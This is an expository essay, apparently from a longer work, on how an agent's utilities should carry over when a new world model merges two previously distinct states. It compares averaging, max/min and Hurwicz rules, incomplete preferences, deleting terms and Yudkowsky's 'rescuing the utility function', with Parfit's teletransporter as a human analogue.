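The ends keep their values, the order is intact, and the inner squares are close to the 1.33 and 2.67 that even spacing would give. The procedure doesn't use the agent's beliefs about where it was standing, so the result doesn't depend on when the agent made the discovery. It preserves the value of a single high-value square less well. If the middle square had been worth 10 and the rest 0, the two inner squares of the new corridor would be worth 2.70 and 2.83.

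In a corridor, a square's neighbours help to identify it. The particles offer no such help, because exchanging the labels 1 and 2 turns A into B and leaves everything else alone. Let w be the weight that φ gives to A when it translates M, and consider an action that leaves the boxes as they are. In the old model, A stays A and B stays B. After a trip through the new model and back, each of them becomes A with probability w and B with probability 1 − w. The divergence for these two columns is

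−ln w − ln(1 − w),

which is 1.83 at w = 0.2 and reaches its minimum of 1.39 at w = 0.5. De Blanc's procedure therefore values M at 5, the same as equal-weight averaging.

It also has the same trouble with duplicate labels. If the old model had two labels for B, the sum would have three such terms, the best weights would be 1/3 each, and M would be worth 3.33. The reason is that D counts every column once. If the agent multiplied each column by its relative credence in that state, the sum would be

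−0.2 × ln w − 0.8 × ln(1 − w),

which is smallest at w = 0.2, and M would be worth 2. So when the structure cannot distinguish between the merged states, the result depends on how much each old state counts in the error, and the agent is back to choosing between equal weights and credences. Designers of planning algorithms that merge states have to choose a weighting function for much the same reason.

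### Theories of changing awareness

Theories of awareness growth give only partial guidance on credences when distinctions disappear. Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed, preserves the ratio of LL's probability to RR's, which is 3 to 2 in the running example, but does not determine M's probability. If the agent started with equal credences, M could have a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 without breaking the rule. In the running example, Bose–Einstein counting would break the rule because it makes LL and RR equally likely.

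Bradley's account doesn't help because it cannot join possibilities, and other proposals fit a merge awkwardly. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) allows a discovery to "nullify" old states, reducing their probability to zero. Describing the merge as nullifying A and B and adding M would make M entirely new, with no connection to the utilities of 10 and 0. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) separates revising the set of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to it. In a merge, finding the map f would belong to the first stage and assigning M's probability to the second, but neither stage would give M a utility.

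Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, comes closest to the problem, because he lets outcomes become coarser as well as finer. His six axioms, modelled on Savage's, imply that the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness, that surviving events keep their relative probabilities, and that surviving outcomes keep their utilities, apart from a possible change of unit and zero point. When just two outcomes survive, the condition on utilities requires only that LL stay above RR. It puts no limit on M, which could even be worth more than 10. Dietrich calls it a "dynamic dominance violation" when a merged outcome is worth more than each of its parts.

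To exclude such cases, he defines a stricter, "classical" agent, for which the utility of a merged outcome is a probability-weighted average of the old utilities. The weights come from a single probability measure that stays the same at every level of awareness. Because this form of credence weighting fixes the weights in advance, the machine that exchanges the particles would not affect it.

Dietrich offers this agent as a benchmark but doubts that it is realistic, because someone who can evaluate the finer outcomes well enough to average them would presumably be able to tell them apart. This doubt doesn't apply to the running example, where the agent remembers A and B and has stopped distinguishing them for a good reason. But his justification for averaging doesn't apply there either, because his finer outcomes are real and the agent just doesn't distinguish them, whereas M contains no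 finer outcomes.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson consider agents that expect their awareness to grow but don't know what they will become aware of. They argue that if such an agent foresees no change other than greater awareness, it should not predict that its preference between two actions will change, because its later self will differ only in being more aware, and it ought to defer to that self. An agent that did predict such a change would give something up now to stop itself from later acting on its own better understanding.

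This gives credence weighting some support. An agent that now prefers "both right" to "one in each", and knows that it will use equal weights after a merge, can predict that this preference will reverse, whereas under credence weighting it predicts no reversal for that pair. But the agent loses some of its old preferences whatever the value of M, so an agent that was sure a merge was coming could not fully obey the principle under any rule. Steele and Stefánsson explicitly leave aside changes that delete possibilities.

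They defend a matching principle for credences with a betting argument. If an agent's present credence in a claim differs from the credence it expects to have later, a bookmaker can sell it a bet now and buy the bet back later at a price that guarantees the agent a loss. After a merge, this argument still works for bets on whether there is one particle in each box. It does not apply to the 1 to 4 ratio between A and B, because nobody can settle a bet on whether it was A or B once the particles have no labels.

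## Taking the maximum or the minimum

Both kinds of averaging need weights, and the agent will find any choice of weights hard to defend. It can avoid this problem by giving M the highest or lowest of the old utilities. If M replaces states with utilities u₁, …, uₙ, the maximum rule sets v(M) = max(u₁, …, uₙ) and the minimum rule sets v(M) = min(u₁, …, uₙ). In the running example, the maximum rule makes M the best state, with a utility of 10, and the minimum rule makes it the worst, with a utility of 0.

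Taking the maximum guarantees that M is worth at least as much as every state it replaces, and 10 is the lowest value that does so. Taking the minimum guarantees that M is worth no more than any of them, and 0 is the highest value that does so.

Familiar examples support both rules. A reader who would much rather have dined with Mark Twain than with Samuel Clemens, and then learns that they are the same man, will probably take the maximum, because the low opinion of Clemens came from not knowing what he had written. Oedipus takes the minimum when he learns that his wife is his mother. In both cases, one of the old values reflected an important feature that the other left out. An agent whose programmer simply assigned 10 to A and 0 to B has no such feature to help it choose between the rules.

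### Rules that need only a ranking

To apply either rule, the agent only has to know which of the old states was best or worst. This suits an agent whose utilities show an order and nothing more, so that any rescaling that keeps the order is harmless. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the rules that respect every such rescaling. A rule F is order invariant if

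F(φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ)) = φ(F(x₁, …, xₙ))

for every strictly increasing function φ that maps the scale onto itself. In words, rescaling the utilities and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then rescaling.

Means fail this test, as the air-quality scales showed. If the scale has no top or bottom, an order-invariant rule must return one of the old utilities. Suppose A and B have utilities 0 and 10, and a rule gives 5 for the state that replaces them. Some order-preserving rescaling keeps 0 and 10 fixed but moves 5 to 7. The utilities of A and B haven't changed, so the rule still gives 5, but order invariance requires 7. The same argument excludes every number except 0 and 10.

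Marichal and Mesiar report that if the rule also treats the old states alike and never lowers its result when an old utility rises, it must be an order statistic, such as the lowest utility, the second lowest or the highest. For two merged states, this leaves only the minimum and the maximum, while for three it also allows the median. The mode, which returns the most common utility and settles ties in favour of the lowest, is order invariant but can fall when an old utility rises. The mode of 10, 10 and 0 is 10, but if one of the 10s rises to 11, all three utilities are different and the mode drops to 0.

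Unlike the median, the minimum and maximum ignore duplicate labels. They also give the same result whatever the order of discovery, and the agent needs to store only one number for each merged state. Choquet integrals are a large family of rules that includes weighted means and order statistics. Marichal shows that only four of them let an agent merge in stages in this way: the minimum, the maximum, always taking the first utility on the list, and always taking the last.

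The argument from order invariance is weaker for the agent in the running example, because its utilities also describe its choices between gambles, and a rescaling that preserves the order of the utilities can change those choices. An agent that has only a ranking but remembers its credences can also give M the utility of the likelier state. This gives M a value of 0, as taking the minimum does, but because B was likelier than A rather than because B was worse.

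### Choice under complete ignorance

Economists and mathematicians arrived at similar rules in the 1950s by studying choice under complete ignorance, where an agent knows what each option would yield in each state of nature but has no probabilities for those states. If we treat the old descriptions A and B as the states and list each option's results in that order, M is (10, 0), and LL is (6, 6) because it is worth 6 either way. The maximin criterion, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option whose worst result is best. It prefers LL to M, as the minimum rule does. The maximum rule corresponds to maximax, which compares only the best results.

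The most general theorem is that of Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, a paper first published in 1972. It assumes that the agent ranks options consistently, whatever other options are available, and that its ranking meets three conditions:

- an option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall;
- exchanging the names of the states makes no difference;
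- splitting a state into duplicates makes no difference.

These imply that two options with the same best result and the same worst result are equally good. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a 2020 essay, gives a short proof for three states. Compare (10, 0, 0) with (0, 10, 10). Each option gives the same result in the second and third states, so the agent can treat those two states as one and compare (10, 0) with (0, 10). These differ only in the names of the states, so they tie. Therefore (10, 0, 0) ties with (0, 10, 10), and also with (10, 10, 0), which has the same results as (0, 10, 10) in another order. Any option (10, x, 0) with x between 0 and 10 is at least as good as (10, 0, 0) and no better than (10, 10, 0), so it ties with both.

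So only the best and worst old utilities in a merge can affect the value of M. If a third state C, worth 1, also turns out to be M, C doesn't change M's value.

John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, added conditions that select particular rules. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates the theorems and remarks that the condition on duplicates captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other. If changing the unit or zero point of the utilities never affects a choice, and the ranking has no sudden jumps, then for some fixed α between 0 and 1 the agent ranks options by

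α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result).

To single out maximin, Milnor instead required that if two options are both optimal, an option whose result is halfway between theirs in every state must also be optimal. For example, (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) tie, and the option halfway between them is (0, 5, 5). It has the same worst result but a lower best result, so it can be as good as the others only if the best result has no weight.

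A further condition, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) call bonus invariance, leads back to equal weights. It requires that adding the same bonus to every option's result in one state should not change the choice. The minimum rule violates this condition. It ranks RR (3, 3) above M (10, 0), but if every option gets a bonus of 10 in the second state, it ranks M (10, 10) above RR (3, 13).

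| Condition | Plain mean | Minimum | Maximum, or a mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates make no difference | no | yes | yes |
| A bonus in one state makes no difference | yes | no | no |
| A compromise between optimal options is optimal | yes | yes | no |
| Raising any one old utility raises the value | yes | no | no |

The literature on ranking sets reaches a similar conclusion without using states of nature. The proof of the Kannai–Peleg theorem used the lemma that every set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. Barberà, Barrett and Pattanaik (1984), in *On Some Axioms for Ranking Sets of Alternatives*, derive the same result from two "fairly mild axioms": simple dominance, a weaker form of dominance that covers only sets of one or two things, and a version of independence.

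Even this weaker form rules out the pure maximum and the pure minimum. According to the survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, each rule can satisfy this form if it uses the other extreme to break ties. Within a single merge, this change makes no difference because there are no ties. No old state belongs to two new ones, so under a strict ranking no two new states have the same best or worst member.

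The theorem that singles out the minimum with this tie-breaker assumes "simple uncertainty aversion", the axiom that a middling thing for certain is better than a pair of things, one better and one worse. Applied to A, LL and B, this axiom directly implies that LL is better than M. The agent was trying to decide whether this was so, so the theorem gives it little help. The corresponding theorem for the maximum assumes the opposite attitude and has the same weakness.

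### How well a merge fits the setting

Arrow and Hurwicz describe complete ignorance as having no prior information that singles out any state, and they don't assume a fixed list of states. Both features suit a merge, because nothing in the new model singles out A or B, and the number of old labels may be arbitrary.

But the agent in the running example had credences of 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B, so it was not ignorant. Before the merge, it would rather have received 10 in B than in A, so it would have rejected the condition that swapping the names A and B makes no difference.

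A defender of the minimum or maximum can reply that these credences were about a distinction that does not exist. That is true, but the same discovery also removes what the agent was supposed to be ignorant about. When an agent is completely ignorant about which state is the actual one, maximin protects it in case that state is the worst. Here the agent has nothing to protect itself against, because no observation will ever show that M was really B.

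The condition on duplicates has also been criticized in its original setting. In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) shows that it conflicts with strong dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. The options (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie by symmetry. Splitting the second state gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which must also tie by the condition on duplicates. By symmetry, (1, 2, 2) ties with (2, 2, 1). So (2, 1, 1) ties with (2, 2, 1), although (2, 2, 1) is better in the second state and equal in the others. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for choice under ignorance depends on how one divides the states, so the plain mean is no worse than its rivals in this respect.

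Strong dominance is less compelling for merges than for choices under ignorance. An agent choosing under ignorance could benefit from an improvement in the second state, since that state might be the actual one, but none of M's old labels can turn out to be the actual one. Still, the minimum and maximum would give M the same value whether C had been worth 0.01 or 9.99, so an agent that wants its old preferences to shape its new ones has a reason to object to both rules.

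Even without the condition on duplicates, an agent may still have to take the maximum or the minimum. Maskin considers agents that have only a ranking and accept strong dominance. Given a few other conditions, including that states in which all options are equally good don't matter, such an agent must either compare the worst results first, then the second worst and so on, or start with the best results and work down. For M and LL, the first rule agrees with the minimum and the second with the maximum.

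An agent might also try to put its credences back into the minimum rule. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) studies a similar approach, in which the agent multiplies the result in each state by that state's degree of membership. This works for expected welfare, but the maximin version violates two of the paper's conditions for a reasonable criterion. Multiplying in this way can make the better of two states count as the worse one. For example, if a state worth 10 has a degree of 0.01 and a state worth 3 has a degree of 1, the products are 0.1 and 3.

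### How a single label can set the value

Ignoring the credences causes the clearest problem under the maximum rule. The rule ranks M above LL, although four fifths of the credence now on M was on B, the worst state. Before the merge, the agent would have traded "one particle in each box" for "both left" without hesitation, but after it the agent makes the opposite trade.

Extreme labels make this worse. Suppose the old model had a further state D, worth 1,000, with a credence of 0.001 taken from B, and D also turns out to be M. Under the maximum rule, M is worth 1,000. Under credence weighting, it is worth (0.1 × 10 + 0.399 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000) / 0.5 = 4. An agent using the maximum rule would now give up LL for a gamble that yields M with probability 1/300 and RR otherwise, because it would value the gamble at about 6.3.

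If D had been worth −1,000, M would be worth −1,000 under the minimum rule and 0 under credence weighting. An agent using the minimum rule would take RR for certain over a gamble that gives LL 299 times out of 300 and otherwise M, since that gamble would be worth only about 2.6. If someone entered D's utility by mistake, that mistake alone would determine what the agent does about M. Extreme values are the most likely to contain large errors, so a rule that always selects an extreme tends to select errors.

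Repeated merges make the problem worse, because a later merge can never lower a merged state's value under the maximum rule or raise it under the minimum rule. If a merged state has n ancestors whose utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, its expected value is 10n/(n + 1) under the maximum rule and 10/(n + 1) under the minimum rule. These values are 6.67 and 3.33 with two ancestors, 9 and 1 with nine, and 9.9 and 0.1 with 99.

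This drift matters because it shifts the utilities of merged states but not those of surviving states. An equal shift to every state would be harmless, because the zero point of utility is arbitrary. A new state with nine ancestors has a higher utility than a surviving state nine times out of ten under the maximum rule, one time in ten under the minimum rule, and half the time under plain averaging. An agent that uses the maximum rule therefore comes to favour states just because they replaced many others.

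### The Hurwicz mixture

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the mixture of best and worst in 1951. For a merge, it gives

v(M) = α × max(u₁, …, uₙ) + (1 − α) × min(u₁, …, uₙ),

where α measures the agent's optimism. In the running example, M is worth 10α, so it ranks above RR if α is more than 0.3 and above LL if α is more than 0.6. Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, discuss the same formula as a way to price an investment when the investor knows only the lowest and highest possible gains.

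When α is 0.5, M is worth 5, the same as under equal-weight averaging, but extra labels for B no longer lower the value. The order of discovery doesn't matter either, provided the agent stores both extremes and not just the value 5.

The mixture still depends only on the highest and lowest values. Adding a thousand labels worth 9 would leave M at 10α, while adding a single label worth 1,000 would make it 1,000α.

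*A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) addresses the first of these faults by sorting the utilities and weighting each position in the order. If every weight is positive, raising any old utility raises the result. But the result again depends on the number of labels. For example, A and B give 5 when each has one label and the weights are 1/2 and 1/2, but 2.5 when B has two labels and the weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

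Choosing α is also a problem. In Milnor's proof, α is the sure utility that the agent finds exactly as good as an option worth 1 or 0. For an agent facing a merge, α is the value of a state that replaces one state worth 1 and another worth 0. Knowing that value would settle all other merges, but finding it is the problem the agent started with. An agent with only a ranking can't use the mixture at all, since Maskin notes that the theorem behind it fails without utilities of the right kind.

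One argument for setting α at 0.5 comes from minimax regret, which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists with maximin and expected welfare as one of the three most prominent criteria for choice under uncertainty. Under minimax regret, the agent minimises the most it could fall short of the best available option. In a choice between M and LL, taking LL falls short by 4 if M counts as A, and taking M falls short by 6 if M counts as B, so the agent takes LL. In a choice between M and RR, taking RR falls short by 7 if M counts as A, and taking M falls short by 3 if M counts as B, so the agent takes M. In general, the agent prefers M to a surviving state if that state is worth less than 5.

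The problem is that an option's regret depends on which other options are available. If RR had been worth 4.5, M would still beat it when they were the only two options, because M's largest shortfall would be 4.5 and RR's would be 5.5. Adding LL would raise M's largest shortfall to 6, and M would then rank below RR.

### Leaving M unranked

The agent could keep the whole interval from 0 to 10 instead of picking one number. M is then better than any state worth less than 0, worse than any state worth more than 10, and unranked against everything in between, including LL and RR.

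This differs from indifference, because if the agent were indifferent between M and LL, any improvement to LL would make it better than M. With the interval, LL could rise from 6 to 6.5 and still be unranked against M. If the agent can choose among M, LL and RR, it still rejects RR because LL is better, and it may take either M or LL.

How often the agent can't rank two options depends on how it compares intervals. An equal chance of M or LL is worth between 3 and 8, and an equal chance of M or RR is worth between 1.5 and 6.5. If the agent ranks one option above another only when its lowest value is above the other's highest, it can't rank these gambles, although the first is better by 1.5 whatever M is worth. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes preferring one option to another if and only if both its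 best-case and worst-case values are higher. This rule ranks the first gamble above the second.

The criterion can also be too decisive. If a second merged state N had an interval from 1 to 11, the criterion would rank N above M, even though N might be worth 1 and M 10. A stricter agent would rank one option above another only if it was better for every combination of values in the intervals.

Bardier and colleagues compute the best and worst cases over a set of probability distributions, which suggests a way to narrow the interval. The interval runs from 0 to 10 when A can have any weight. If the agent is sure only that the right weight lies between its old credence share of 0.2 and the equal share of 0.5, M is worth between 2 and 5. LL is then better than M, and only RR remains unranked against M.

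The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they can lead an agent to a worse result over a sequence of choices. Suppose the agent has LL and someone offers to exchange it for M. Neither is better, so the agent may accept. If someone then offers RR for M, the agent may accept for the same reason. It would then have RR, worth 3, although it could have kept LL, worth 6.

The sequence above resembles a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a money-pump argument as one showing that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The sequence doesn't meet this definition because the agent may accept both exchanges but doesn't have to.

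The result follows only with further assumptions. Under one proposed principle, an agent should avoid any situation in which it might make itself worse off and could not make itself better off. Critics reply that the agent can enter such a situation and then not make the bad choice. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that money-pump conclusions, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions, and that a crucial one in the argument for complete preferences is probably false.

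The agent could also adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up LL, it would refuse RR and keep M. This prevents the loss, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its past offers. An agent that exchanged LL for M would refuse RR as if M were worth at least 6, while an agent that started with M could still exchange it for RR. If the agent knows the whole sequence in advance, it can instead choose among the three final results, reject RR, and stick to its plan.

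The gap between M and LL could mean that the agent's preferences are incomplete or that they are indeterminate. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) describes both interpretations with the example of someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. Applied to M, the second interpretation would allow many complete rankings without settling which is the agent's own. On each of them, at least one of the two exchanges is a mistake. If M is worth less than 6, the agent should have kept LL, and if M is worth more than 3, it should have kept M. An agent with indeterminate preferences therefore has a reason not to make both exchanges, even if it can't say which one was the mistake.

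### The minimum as a cautious default

The minimum is easiest to defend as a temporary value, used while a designer is unsure what an agent should want. In inverse reward design, for example, an agent treats the reward function it was given as evidence about the one its designers intended, and a cautious version of the agent plans for the worst of the reward functions that fit this evidence. If one such function gives M a reward of 10 and another gives it 0, the agent avoids M and takes LL, which is worth 6 under both. It can ask its designers about M later.

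Taking the minimum makes sense if the designers have an opinion about M that the agent doesn't know, because M might then be worth 0 to them. If they have no opinion about M and valued only the distinction between A and B, the agent has no such risk to guard against.

Being cautious also usually means being reluctant to change things. Piermont and Pivato motivate their cautious chooser with bureaucrats and managers who, before any decision, ask how it could go badly wrong. But the minimum rule gives a state the same value whether the agent is entering it or already in it. If the boxes already contain one particle each, an agent that values M at 0 would sacrifice up to 3 units of utility to turn M into RR. Under credence weighting, it would sacrifice at most 1. If M had also replaced the state worth −1,000, the agent would sacrifice up to 1,003 units to reach RR, and it might do a lot of damage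 in the process. A designer who wants the agent to be careful would have to add a separate instruction, such as to leave the boxes alone until someone decides what M is worth.

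## Discarding the preference

Every rule so far uses 10, 0, or both to calculate M's value. An agent could object to using either number. Its preference for A over B presupposes a distinction that the world lacks, so the agent might discard the preference and both utilities with it.

Discarding the preference is sometimes clearly right. Suppose a judge in the 1600s values the hanging of a witch at 10 and the hanging of any other woman at −100. He then learns that nobody is a witch, so "Anne, a witch, hangs" and "Anne, who is no witch, hangs" describe the same event. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Derek Parfit uses witches as an example of something whose existence we are right to deny, since there were "only persecuted women". If the judge had been 95% sure that Anne was a witch, credence weighting would value her hanging at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and he would still approve of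 it. He should instead discard the value he gave to hanging witches and value Anne's hanging at −100.

An agent that discards its preference but still needs a number for M can give M a neutral constant. Alternatively, it can delete the part of its utility function that mentions the labels and recalculate everything from what remains. (Leaving M unranked avoids the need for a number, but has costs of its own.)

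### A neutral constant

Zero, the obvious constant, has no fixed meaning on a utility scale. Adding 100 to all the agent's old utilities changes none of its choices among the old states, but it raises LL from 6 to 106 and RR from 3 to 103. A merged state M set to 0 is then 103 below RR instead of 3. On the original scale, the agent would exchange RR for a gamble between LL and M if the chance of LL was above 50%, but on the new scale the chance would have to be above 97%.

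If the agent instead subtracts 100 from every utility, LL is worth −94, RR is worth −97 and A was worth −90. M, at 0, is now better than anything in the old model. The agent would give up LL for a gamble with a 4% chance of M and a 96% chance of RR.

The agent can avoid this by defining "neutral" in terms of its other utilities. For example, it could give M the utility it expects if M is not the case, which is (0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.5 = 4.8. Learning that there is one particle in each box would then be neither good nor bad news, whatever the unit and zero point.

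But a value of 4.8 still gives the agent a definite opinion about M. The agent would sacrifice up to 1.8 units of utility to turn RR into M, although none of its earlier views about A, B or M support doing so. The value also depends on states unrelated to the merge. If LL had been worth 16 instead of 6, M would be worth 10.8, which is more than A was ever worth.

If no old state survives, the agent has nothing to measure neutrality against, so it assigns the same constant value to every new state. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes an imaginary agent in roughly this position. The agent wants as much diamond as possible, and its programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Its hypotheses include only universes in which atoms are indivisible. When it sees the results of quantum experiments,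 its best explanation is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

Arbital points out that an agent would behave the same way if it accepted that universes made of quarks were possible but gave them all the same utility. A constant cancels out of every comparison, so only the remaining credence in the old model affects the agent's choices. In the earlier choice between the green button (A in the old model), the red button (B) and LL, suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 in the new model and values every state in that model at c.

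| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Green | 0.99c + 0.01 × 10 = 0.99c + 0.1 |
| LL | 0.99c + 0.01 × 6 = 0.99c + 0.06 |
| Red | 0.99c + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99c |

The agent presses green, as it would have before it heard of the new model. It discarded its utilities because it took the new model seriously, and as a result it acts as if the old model were certain.

### Deleting a term

The judge's opinion of witchcraft was separate from his opinion of hanging, so he did not need a constant. Designers often write utility functions as sums of separate terms, so deleting the terms that refer to nothing may seem like the natural fix.

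Suppose an agent looks after the boxes and a lamp, and its utility function is

100 × (1 if particle 1 is on the left, otherwise 0) + 1 × (1 if the lamp is off, otherwise 0).

The agent can sort the particles with the lamp on, which gives it a 90% chance of getting particle 1 into the left box, or leave them alone with the lamp off, which gives it a 50% chance. Sorting is worth 90 and leaving them alone is worth 50 + 1 = 51, where the 1 is for keeping the lamp off, so the agent sorts. It then learns that there is no such thing as particle 1 and deletes the term for that particle. Sorting is now worth 0 and leaving the particles alone is worth 1.

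The preference about the lamp now determines that choice and every other choice the agent makes. Its weight of 1 no longer makes it minor, because the unit of utility is arbitrary and a weight of 1,000 would lead to the same behaviour. Before the deletion, the agent would not have smashed a box to reduce the chance of the lamp being on from 2% to 1% if that lowered the chance of particle 1 being on the left by more than 0.01 percentage points. Now it would smash both boxes for the same reduction. The agent's designer may have added the lamp preference only to break ties, and may never have considered what an agent with no other goal would do.

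The lamp term is the only term in the agent's utility function. Without it, every outcome would have the same utility, and the agent would be indifferent between leaving the boxes alone and burning down the building.

Deletion can also damage preferences that do not involve the merged states. Let L₁ be 1 if particle 1 is on the left and 0 otherwise, and let L₂ be the same for particle 2. One way to write the utilities in the running example is

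U = 3 + 7L₁ − 3L₂ − L₁L₂.

This gives the correct values of 10 for A, 6 for LL, 3 for RR and 0 for B. The terms 7L₁ and −3L₂ each refer to a particular particle, so the agent deletes them. The last term can stay because L₁L₂ is 1 only when both particles are on the left, which the new model can express. This leaves 3 − L₁L₂, which makes RR worth 3 and LL worth 2. The agent now prefers RR to LL, reversing its original preference, although it has learned nothing about either. The other rules all preserved the original preference.

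A more careful agent could leave the surviving states as they are and delete only what distinguishes A from B. It would write each utility as a value for "one particle in each box" plus an adjustment for the labels, then drop the adjustment. But it could split each utility into these two parts in many ways.

| Value of "one in each box" | Adjustment for A | Adjustment for B | Same result as |
|---|---|---|---|
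| 0 | +10 | 0 | minimum |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | maximum |
| 5 | +5 | −5 | equal-weight averaging |
| 2 | +8 | −2 | credence weighting |

All four rows describe the same old preferences, so the agent needs some further reason to prefer one of them. The judge had such a reason because he thought hanging a woman was terrible unless she was a witch. Witchcraft was an exception to a value he already held, and removing the exception restored that value. Neither A nor B is an exception to the other in this way.

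### Rescuing the utility function

The main argument against discarding the preference is a principle that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He imagines that people value warmth in the world for its own sake, and that scientists then prove heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Picturing fast particles gives nobody a warm feeling, and some people are horrified that the universe seems to contain no heat.

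Yudkowsky replies that "there is really no such thing as heat" is a claim about values that looks like a claim about physics. Physics shows that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, but not that heat must be basic to be valuable. Warm water still contains heat, because the jostling particles are the heat. He proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Someone who follows this principle will still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter after learning the physics.

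Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first is confused, because it has positive feelings about warmth and doesn't know whether moving particles deserve them. The second has erased every feeling about warmth. The third values kinetic energy the way people used to value warmth. The second doesn't want its feelings back, and the third doesn't want to stop valuing kinetic energy, so both are consistent. The confused agent therefore can't decide which of the two to become just by seeking consistency. Yudkowsky appeals instead to its intuitions, since it hardly seems sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere.

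This appeal relies on something humans have and an artificial agent may lack. Arbital also notes that people are perhaps lucky to be unable to rewrite their own feelings, because someone who accepts an argument for discarding warmth still has the old feelings and can change their mind. A program that overwrites its utility function cannot reconsider in this way unless it keeps a copy of the old one.

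For a merge, the principle fails in the same way as copying the old utilities did, because M would have to inherit both 10 from A and 0 from B. This problem doesn't arise with heat, because only one old value attaches to the moving particles. The article discusses what it calls complex rescues, but its example is a split rather than a merge. Someone who valued "heat" in general learns that the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace are physically different, and by default both inherit the old value.

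The same conflict appears if the agent tries to rescue the terms of its utility function one at a time. In the formula above, having particle 1 on the left adds 7 and having particle 2 on the left subtracts 3. If both are just particles, then "a particle on the left" has two conflicting values, 7 and −3. An agent that averages them gives each particle on the left a value of 2. With N particles on the left, its utility is 3 + 2N, minus 1 if both are on the left, so RR is worth 3, M is worth 5 and LL is worth 6. The agent adds this equal-weight averaging itself, since it isn't part of the principle.

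Yudkowsky suggests another test, asking what someone would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to panic about it. An agent that had always known there were three states would presumably have had some utility for M, but the old utilities of A and B don't show what that utility would have been.

### Going back before the mistake

Arbital also considers values based on a factual error. Suppose someone believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric, and concluded that caloric made warmth good. When caloric turns out not to exist, they could look for the nearest substitute, such as electricity, or give up on warmth altogether. Yudkowsky would rather they return to the good feeling about warmth, which came before the theory, and attach it to kinetic energy. Someone who defined goodness as whatever God commands, and then stopped believing in God,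 can likewise return to the moral feelings that the definition was meant to explain.

This is the most reasonable way to discard the preference in a merge. The agent drops the 10 and the 0 and values M based on whatever led to them, just as the woman with the spring water could work out the water's effects again if she had valued it for her health.

This requires something to go back to. Yudkowsky accepts that people can't go back beyond feelings they were born with, and an agent whose programmer simply typed in 10 and 0 likewise can't go back beyond those numbers.

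Learning that a value came from a false belief also isn't always a good reason to give it up. Yudkowsky points out that the belief that God created all souls equal seems to have contributed to the opposition to slavery. Someone who loses that belief need not become neutral about slavery. Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's moral thinking to keep when part of it rests on a mistake.

### Survival and replacement

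Philosophers have argued for decades about a merge in human values. Parfit imagines a Teletransporter that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body on Earth and destroys the body, while another machine builds an exact copy on Mars. The person on Mars seems to remember pressing the button on Earth. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, while others believe the traveller dies and a mere Replica takes over. Someone who sees these as two possibilities might value survival at 10 and replacement by an exact copy at 0.

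On the view that Parfit calls Reductionism, there is no soul, and a person's survival just consists in physical and psychological continuity. To support this view, he describes a range of operations in which surgeons replace different proportions of a patient's cells with exact duplicates. The patient survives if they replace none, but replacing all of them is much like using the Teletransporter, and many people would say that the patient is gone.

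If the question "will that person be me?" always had an answer, there would have to be a critical set of cells somewhere between these extremes. The patient would survive the replacement of those cells, but not of a few more. Nobody could discover where this border was, because every resulting person would be inclined to believe he was the patient. Parfit concludes that the question is empty in the middle of the range. The patient can know everything that will happen without having an answer, because there is "only a single possibility" and the question is just how to describe it.

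The old model therefore had two states for such an operation, and the new model has one. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls survival and replacement in these cases "merely different descriptions of the same outcome". He thinks some other hard questions about minds do involve different possibilities. For example, an unfamiliar creature that wriggles after an injury may be in great pain or may feel nothing, and he insists that these are different.

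Other philosophers dispute where the merge applies. Otsuka (2016) argues that it can be rational to anticipate the experiences of someone who results from one's own division, but not those of a replica. A person who divides turns into somebody else, whereas a replica only takes the person's place. Anyone who accepts this can base their preference on a difference that the new model still contains.

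### The Extreme Claim and the Moderate Claim

If Reductionism is true, the merge also affects ordinary life. Many people believe, at least implicitly, that a deep further fact determines whether the person who wakes up in their bed tomorrow will be them or just someone very like them. According to Parfit, no such fact exists. On his view, waking up with the further fact and waking up without it are the same outcome, and people have to decide whether to value that outcome like survival, like replacement, or in some other way.

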